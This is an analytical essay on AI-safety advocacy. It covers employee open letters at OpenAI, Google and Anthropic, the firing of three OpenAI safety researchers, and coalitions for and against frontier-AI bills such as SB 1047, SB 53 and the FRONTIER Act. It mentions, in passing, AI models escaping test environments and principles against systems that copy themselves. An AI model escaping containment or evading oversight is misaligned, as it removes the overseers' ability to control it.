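Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless while offering few details. The agreements they were protesting kept them from giving details, but readers still had little to judge the accusation by.

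The companies granted some of the letter's requests. OpenAI had begun in May, before the letter appeared, to release former staff from promises not to criticise it, so the letter did not cause that change. In the autumn OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic added to its responsible scaling policy a promise that non-disparagement terms would not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Neither company agreed to protect people who published confidential information, which is the protection whistleblowers need most.

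Former employees can speak more freely, although they can no longer threaten to leave. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 experts who warned California's attorney general in April 2025 about the company's for-profit plans. Current employees can still organize in large numbers when they don't need to reveal secrets. In *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, Paoli (2025) described a protest about what Amazon's AI would do to democracy, jobs and the environment.

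### "We Will Not Be Divided"

A company that keeps a safety rule can lose business to a rival that drops it. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon tried to get Google and OpenAI to allow these uses.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They believed that officials were making each company fear the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their answer: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the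 others stand." They were trying to create common knowledge across the two companies.

Signatories could stay anonymous in public but had to prove they had a Google or OpenAI email address, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. Readers could therefore trust the total without managers learning who had signed. But whoever checks the addresses could leak them, and a nervous colleague can't ask an anonymous signatory for advice.

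The list of signatories grew quickly, mostly at Google. The Decoder reported early counts of nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google. Fanpage.it's *L’IA non deve uccidere* gave counts of 65 and 350 for 27 February, and WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gave 93 and 573 for the next day. Kim's *우리는 분열하지 않는다* (2026) reported a total of 957 by 4 March. More than 100 of Google's AI staff had also written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already spoken in favour of Anthropic's position.

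OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway. It officially kept its own limits on weapons and mass surveillance. After critics warned that the military might still use OpenAI's models to watch civilians, the company put in writing a ban on domestic surveillance. Clubic doubted that these limits would survive changes in the law. A wider public controversy added to the pressure for the written ban, and the employees' letter probably did too.

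Google's staff tried again in April, when more than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work because harmful uses could happen without employees knowing. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that Google was close to a deal at the time.

A 2018 protest at Google was more successful. Thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. "We Will Not Be Divided" had fewer signatories, and they did not threaten to leave. They also faced a harder problem, since any company that refused the Pentagon's terms had to worry that its rival would accept them. Google's staff now knew that hundreds of people agreed with them, but they had no promise from OpenAI's management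 that it would refuse the terms.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after the disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, employees of AI companies published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist.

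Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Hadas Gold's CNN article *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Signing takes less courage when your chief executive has signed too, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026). Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191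 from Google and 62 from Meta.

The total was 1,224 a day later, and Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, gave it as 1,324 in early August. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passed on an estimate by Andrew Trask of what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff, from LinkedIn | Signatories |
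|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The staff numbers are the weakest part of this estimate. LinkedIn counts can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles and miss staff who have no profile. The Google figure is far too low for the whole company, so it presumably covers only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, so the search may have counted someone listed under "Google DeepMind, Google" twice.

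Later, when there were 1,386 signatures, Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who had signed, guessed that 8–10% of all staff at the frontier companies had done so. By Trask's staff numbers, the share would be about 5%, even without counting anyone at Meta. Zvi pointed out that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed, and that they would be the hardest for a company to replace.

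### Asking for brakes without braking

Zvi thought so many people signed because they could ask the government to prepare for a slowdown without saying that the time for one had come. It also helped that the word "pacing" lacked the history of "pause" or "shutdown", and that the text did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had attacked the superintelligence statement in 2025, was working at OpenAI when he signed this one. He didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

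By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had added comments, which show that they agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred a well-researched plan to one invented in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of how governments might use powerful AI, and of companies bending regulation to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would leave AI in a few hands.

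Other signatories wanted much more than the statement called for. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. If the statement had called for either a slowdown or a ban, Hadfield and Sawyer probably would not have signed it.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement clause by clause. He thought it was decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". The signatories had written only that a good future "is not guaranteed", while Soares believed experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. He said a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed about it in that way.

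Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that readers would think of models escaping from test environments, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He thought the mention of security measures made superintelligence seem like a problem that ordinary methods could handle. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed and praised its clarity about automated research.

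Zvi agreed with much of this. He preferred Soares's sentence to the original and was sad that the opening wasn't stronger. But he thought that any more explicit text would have lost signatories, and that the word "stop" would have put off many of them. He also thought the organisers were right to be vague about the risks, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. Soares's worry about readers is harder to answer, because a senator who thinks the signatories are worried about hacking may vote for better cybersecurity and consider the request met.

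The statement gave company leaders language they could adopt. Jacob Coxon had signed it while at Anthropic, and after he resigned in September, both Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing. The statement's influence on the government is harder to judge, since employees can't pressure the government by threatening to resign. One reader of Zvi's post thought employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and compared this one to the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little political effect. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, called such letters extremely useful. This reader said officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

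Zvi expects employees to lose this leverage over time. A walkout does less harm to a company whose models do most of its research, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that the models were doing more of the work every month.

### Signing only if others do

An employee who wants to sign something the chief executive opposes needs someone else to provide protection. In October 2025, while collecting names for the superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark offered to keep a record of employees' pledges in the form "I'll sign this if N others from my company do". An OpenAI employee replied that, as far as was known, nobody there had faced retaliation for signing.

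Nobody seems to have announced a group of signatures resulting from Tegmark's offer. Employees may have hesitated because they had to trust Tegmark, a prominent campaigner against their employer's main goal, with a secret that could damage their careers. The OpenAI employee's reply was not very reassuring either, because few people at the companies had signed, and a manager who tolerates a handful of dissenters may not tolerate a hundred.

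"Pacing the Frontier" gave signatories some of the same protection without conditional pledges. It had more than 1,000 names on the day it became public, so the organisers must have collected most of them privately beforehand, and hardly anyone had to be the first to sign in public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some staff protests succeed without a public letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that year in which OpenAI's staff made Brockman retreat. The account starts on 1 June, when the company's chief strategy officer showed employees a preview of a blog post on AI policy. An internal dispute carries less risk of exposing secrets than a public letter, and managers can give way privately.

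Working with outsiders is riskier. About a year after the OpenAI employee's reply to Tegmark, the company fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter the three published afterwards, says Wang coined the term "pacing". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni had been trying to get the companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

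Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones while looking for the source of a news report about the company's model designs. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

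OpenAI said the three employees had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also alleged a further breach of trust that their letter had left out, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Wang said the company told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Balesni called the reasons for the firings "pretextual" in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

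Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi sided with those who distrust the company because of its record, but acknowledged that it might have good legal or ethical reasons for saying so little. Shortly before the firings, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

The firings can frighten colleagues whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what got the three fired has to avoid everything that might have, and Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Employees would also naturally use private messages to organise a protest letter or collect conditional pledges, so the next organiser will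 probably have more trouble recruiting people.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, and set out clearly how staff may work with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Zvi observed that the company would have said so anyway, and thought clear rules for working with outsiders would be an early test of whether it meant it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

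Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand, warning that otherwise the three would not be the last to be fired, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Zvi found that people still at OpenAI made no comment in the first days after the firings. They may have been afraid or known something that outsiders did not.

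## Coalitions to pass and to block laws

Employee protests put pressure on one company at a time, while a law can bind every developer, including those whose staff don't protest. But a law is easier to block than to pass, because opponents can stop it at any stage, from the first committee to the governor's or president's signature.

### How a legislative coalition works

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, a sponsor can also be an outside group that proposes the bill, helps to write it and organises its supporters. The sponsoring groups agree on a text with the legislator and then recruit other organisations, usually through a sign-on letter. California's committee staff list supporters and opponents in the analysis that legislators read before they vote, so even a small group's support is useful.

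The coalition then divides up the legislators. A union visits the Democrats it has endorsed, a religious group visits conservatives, and an AI researcher visits legislators with technical doubts. Groups with many members ask them to phone undecided legislators, who tend to care more about a voter from their own district than about another lobbyist.

Amendments are the hardest part of coalition work. Opponents often ask legislators to change a bill rather than reject it, and these requests can come late. A coalition therefore tries to agree beforehand which changes it would accept, which would end its support, and who may negotiate on its behalf. A group can also announce a conditional position, such as "support if amended", so the bill's author knows which changes would win its support.

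### SB 1047, the bill that failed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with corporate power. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take steps to prevent it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

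The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and most of the organised opposition came afterwards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator rallied company founders against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject instead. Some opponents warned that developers could go to prison, which exaggerated a clause about lying to the state under oath. The most damaging opposition probably came from Wiener's own party. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it publicly.

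The sponsors responded by recruiting a wide range of supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

In August Wiener accepted amendments, many of which Anthropic had requested. They removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalty for false statements, and mostly limited the attorney general to suing after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, so the sponsors had weakened it and gained qualified support from one frontier company.

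The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This can't have been his whole reason, because the bill he signed a year later also applies only to the most powerful models.

### What changed for SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI, led in part by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, around these recommendations, which made it awkward for Newsom to veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure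 AI Project.

SB 53 requires much less than its predecessor. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against employees who warn about such risks. They don't have to be able to shut a model down, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. Dario Amodei has since said, in a reply that Zvi reprinted, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and that supporting any regulation was politically dangerous for the company at the time.

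A company can comply with California's law while disclosing little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, Musk's AI company, which published a general plan with little detail that California has no realistic way to make it improve. But the law's modest requirements also made it easy to copy. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, the Illinois version including audits, and a 2026 federal draft contains some of the California law's provisions almost word for word.

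### Blocking a federal override

Congress can override state laws like these. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. No federal AI law existed to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then rewrote the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would lose some federal broadband money.

Opposition to the ban extended well beyond the AI safety community. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, followed by 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. More than 100 organisations signed a letter to congressional leaders. ARI lobbied against the ban, and Steve Bannon attacked it from the right.

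The turning point came when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had made with Cruz a day earlier. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws that protected children and musicians. Blackburn decided that the exemptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

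That margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. Leicht adds that the "tech right", the investors and officials close to Trump who favoured light regulation, had given up early as public attention grew. It's also hard to say how much the safety groups contributed. They helped bring the opponents together, but the senator who broke the deal was worried about children, artists and conservatives, and hardly at all about runaway AI.

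Republican leaders tried again that winter, proposing to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. State officials, child safety groups and AI safety groups objected again, and so did several prominent Republicans. Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption.

President Trump then acted alone by issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

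An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can scare legislators away from passing one. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, passed a committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". A coalition built to win votes in Congress could do little to help Fiefia. Other groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, contested the executive branch's moves one by one. EPIC responded to the order, to a White House plan for legislation in March, and to the Federal Trade Commission's theory that existing federal law already displaced some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC argued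 each time that the administration lacked the power to override state laws.

### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

In late 2025 Leicht urged the safety community and the tech right to make a deal that exchanged preemption for federal rules on frontier AI. Leicht thought both sides were wrong to believe they didn't need one. People on the tech right saw no reason to compromise while they were winning, and safety advocates hoped their opponents would soon fall from power.

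On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act, which proposed something close to this deal. It would have required companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people used them.

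ARI had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts earlier that week. Leicht complained that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules while linking preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children. He blamed the 2025 alliance, most of whose members would never have traded state laws for frontier safety rules.

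The safety groups gave their own reasons for refusing. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling and would stop states from dealing with new harms while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a federal standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics, and 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even be a basis for discussion.

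Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, made the most careful case against the bill, which he thought would do more harm than good as written. It would override state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. No existing federal override used that phrase, so nobody could be sure how many laws the courts would strike down. He still called the bill the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, because a federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors, who otherwise compete for companies' business by being lenient. He predicted that most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only the state laws that it matched.

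The sponsors tried something like this seven weeks later, on 23 July, when they introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It barred new state obligations for developers on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, called it "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Leicht thought it was worth fighting for. Sponsors select praise for their press releases, and ARI doesn't appear in this one. But the consumer group Public Knowledge had changed sides. It had opposed the June draft because of preemption, offered to work with the sponsors, and endorsed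 the bill after they narrowed the preemption clause.

So Leicht was right that the alliance would reject the first offer, but he underrated its members' ability to negotiate afterwards, and some of them accepted a better offer. It also helped that the groups could use different tactics. ARI's advertisements made the broad clause politically damaging for Trahan, while Public Knowledge and others told the sponsors what would satisfy them. Nobody has shown that they planned this division of labour.

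On 19 November Trahan went further and published a summary of a revised bill that would leave every stronger state law in force. The successive proposals show how far the terms moved:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
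| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on the three subjects it covers | Similar rules for frontier developers, plus emergency powers |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than its own | Much the same structure |

The groups that refused in June had bet that waiting would get them better terms. The terms did improve, but the groups' refusal was not the only cause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack two days before the July bill appeared, and Democrats won both houses of Congress two weeks before Trahan's November revision. The improvement also had a drawback, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. None of the four proposals has become law.

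Waiting for a stronger law makes less sense the sooner one expects a catastrophe. Suppose a strong law reduces the danger twice as much as a weak one for each year it is in force, but takes two years longer to pass, and accepting the weak law now rules out the strong one. If the critical moment is ten years away, the weak law provides 10 units of protection and the strong law provides 16. If it is three years away, the weak law provides three and the strong law two. Many people in AI safety expect that moment within a few years, so by this reasoning they should have been among the most willing to accept a mediocre deal. A group could still refuse if it thought the weak law would do more harm than good, as Bullock thought, or wouldn't pass. Leicht agreed that the June draft almost certainly wouldn't have passed.

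### Anthropic's leaked draft

Companies also write bills. In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Zvi described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The draft was the last item on Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic. He acknowledged that it had good provisions, but his main objections were that some of its language seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI, and that the federal government would have had to meet an enormously high standard to block a company's model itself.

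The draft was one of the three items Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled better. In the company's defence, he cited its work on SB 53 and his June 2026 essay calling for the government to have the power to block model releases, for which people attacked the company fiercely. But a company can sincerely support state laws while Congress does nothing and still prefer a single national law later. Calvin and Amodei had been on the same side in California, where nobody had to choose between state laws and a national one.

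A private draft can also weaken the position of a company's allies, whatever its author intends. If a coalition tells a senator's staff that it won't accept preemption, the staff can answer that the most safety-minded company has already accepted it. Encode and 19 other organisations had told the Senate in September that Congress shouldn't trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

On 30 November Amodei published a new outline for legislation. The legislation would let the government block models that fail independent tests, and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, replied that slowing down wasn't enough.

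### The September letter and three bills

The coalition sent its letter, dated 16 September 2026, to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer while senators were still deciding what to put in their bill. Six days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bill from senators of both parties could appear within a week or so. The signers cited the summer's AI incidents and said that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

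Fewer than half of the 20 organisations work mainly on AI. The rest include Public Citizen, Common Cause, which campaigns for fair elections, and Common Sense Media, which focuses on children. Five people signed as individuals, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's frontier AI law. The letter doesn't ask for a pause. It mentions whistleblowers and child safety only as other matters that deserve attention, which probably made it easier for everyone to agree on its three demands.

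Three bills that could meet these demands were before Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December:

| Demand in the letter | FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | SAFE AI Act, a draft by three House members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets binding safety standards | No | Largely, since a developer would need approval to release an advanced model | Yes |
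| Independent evaluation is mandatory | Yes, by private verifiers | Yes, by private verifiers | Yes, by government evaluators inside the companies |
| States may pass stronger laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act meets all three demands and goes beyond them. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused third parties. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI.

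These results can't be credited to the letter. The FRONTIER Act already required outside audits in July, two months before the groups wrote to the Senate. Trahan's revision met the demand about state laws, but many state officials and House Democrats wanted that too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a newly elected member of the House Democratic leadership, would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. The letter's first and most emphatic demand was for binding government standards, and two months later Trahan's revision still had none. The lawmakers who wrote the SAFE AI Act asked for advice from "experts and safety leaders", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so the signers may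 have had more influence in private meetings than through the letter.

A bill that satisfies the coalition would still need at least four Republican votes in the new Senate, because Democrats will hold 56 seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The demand to protect state laws may be why Republican votes are so hard to find, because preemption was the main thing the industry wanted from a federal law.

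### Election money

Both sides also try to influence who gets elected. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It tried to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee whose spending had made politicians afraid to oppose that industry. Leicht doubted that this would work for AI, because voters care much more about AI than about cryptocurrency, and candidates can gain votes by complaining that big technology companies are targeting them.

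Public First, the opposing network, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson of ARI co-founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future opposed Bores and Public First supported him. Bores had $19 million behind him, according to Leicht, but lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. The attacks made Bores nationally known, so neither side had a clear victory to show its donors. Leicht thought other candidates had learned from the fight to avoid the subject of AI, since taking a position could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

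The November elections went better for supporters of regulation, but it's hard to say how much the money contributed. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Democrats won all over the country, including in many races where AI committees spent nothing.

### What the law lets groups do together

American law allows most joint lobbying, but it treats charities, advocacy groups and political committees differently.

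A 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax, may not support or oppose candidates, but it can lobby a little. Under the formula that many charities choose, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. Signing a letter about a bill uses almost none of this allowance, but drafting the letter and visiting dozens of legislators' offices can use a good deal.

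A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby without limit and spend some money on elections, as long as election spending isn't its main activity. Donations to it aren't tax-deductible. Many charities therefore have a separate advocacy arm, which is why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed the Senate letter instead of the Center for AI Safety. A charity and its advocacy arm can share staff and offices if each pays its share of the costs.

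Super PACs, such as Leading the Future, are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but only independently of the candidates they help. If a super PAC plans an advertisement with a candidate's campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. Two super PACs can divide up races between them because the rule covers coordination with candidates. Campaigns get around the rule by using their public websites to post the messages they want super PACs to run.

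Competing companies can lobby together as well. Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals, but courts have long protected joint requests to the government, so OpenAI and Anthropic can ask Congress to slow them both down. They would run a much greater legal risk if they privately agreed to slow down.

A coalition like the one behind the Senate letter can therefore include all these kinds of organisation as long as it works only on legislation. If its members start to discuss which senators to defeat at the next election, the charities have to leave the meeting.

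## Alliances with groups that have other concerns about AI

Members of a coalition formed around one bill need to agree on little besides that bill. Some safety groups want longer alliances with people who worry mainly about their jobs, children, faith or electricity costs. These people far outnumber those who are deeply worried about superintelligence.

Safety groups offer their partners technical knowledge, famous scientists and, in a few cases, a lot of money, and they gain members, votes and credibility with both Republicans and Democrats. Unions have members in almost every congressional district, and church leaders can get a hearing from Republicans who would never meet a group funded by a co-founder of Facebook. In exchange for this support, safety groups give up some control over what the alliance demands and even more over how their partners explain it. They also have to help if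 a partner's priority comes up for a vote first, or they will look unreliable.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute convened the broadest of these alliances. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that participants wrote the coalition's declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute's copy is dated 26–28 January 2026, a few weeks after the meeting date given in press accounts. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the organisers excluded AI companies because they thought corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions.

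The institute published the declaration on 4 March. By 5 December, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed it. The industry was kept out of the drafting, but one of the individual signatories was Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led AI work at Microsoft.

The 33 principles have something for nearly every partner:

| Partner | A signatory | Principles that address its concerns |
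|---|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers | Share AI's benefits broadly, and don't transform work without democratic support |
| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders | AI shouldn't supplant family, friendship or faith communities |
| Parents' groups | Parents RISE! | Don't exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Consumer groups | Public Citizen | Hold developers liable for defects, and don't bail them out |
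| AI safety groups | PauseAI | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

About a quarter of the principles directly concern catastrophic risk, and most of those fall under the first of five themes, "Keeping Humans in Charge". They include off-switches, independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, and a rule against systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement. Another principle would make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. Opponents of data centres are the only group left out, since no principle mentions buildings, water or electricity.

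The superintelligence clause repeats the demand of the institute's 2025 statement almost word for word, so teachers and evangelicals have endorsed what the institute wanted most, at least formally. But signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any one of them. The AFL-CIO's technology institute added a statement to the declaration with eight demands of its own, from stronger bargaining rights to copyright protection, none of which mentions superintelligence.

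The declaration also demands that AI systems be denied legal personhood. Some people in AI safety might not have chosen this demand, because they want to leave the question open in case future systems can suffer.

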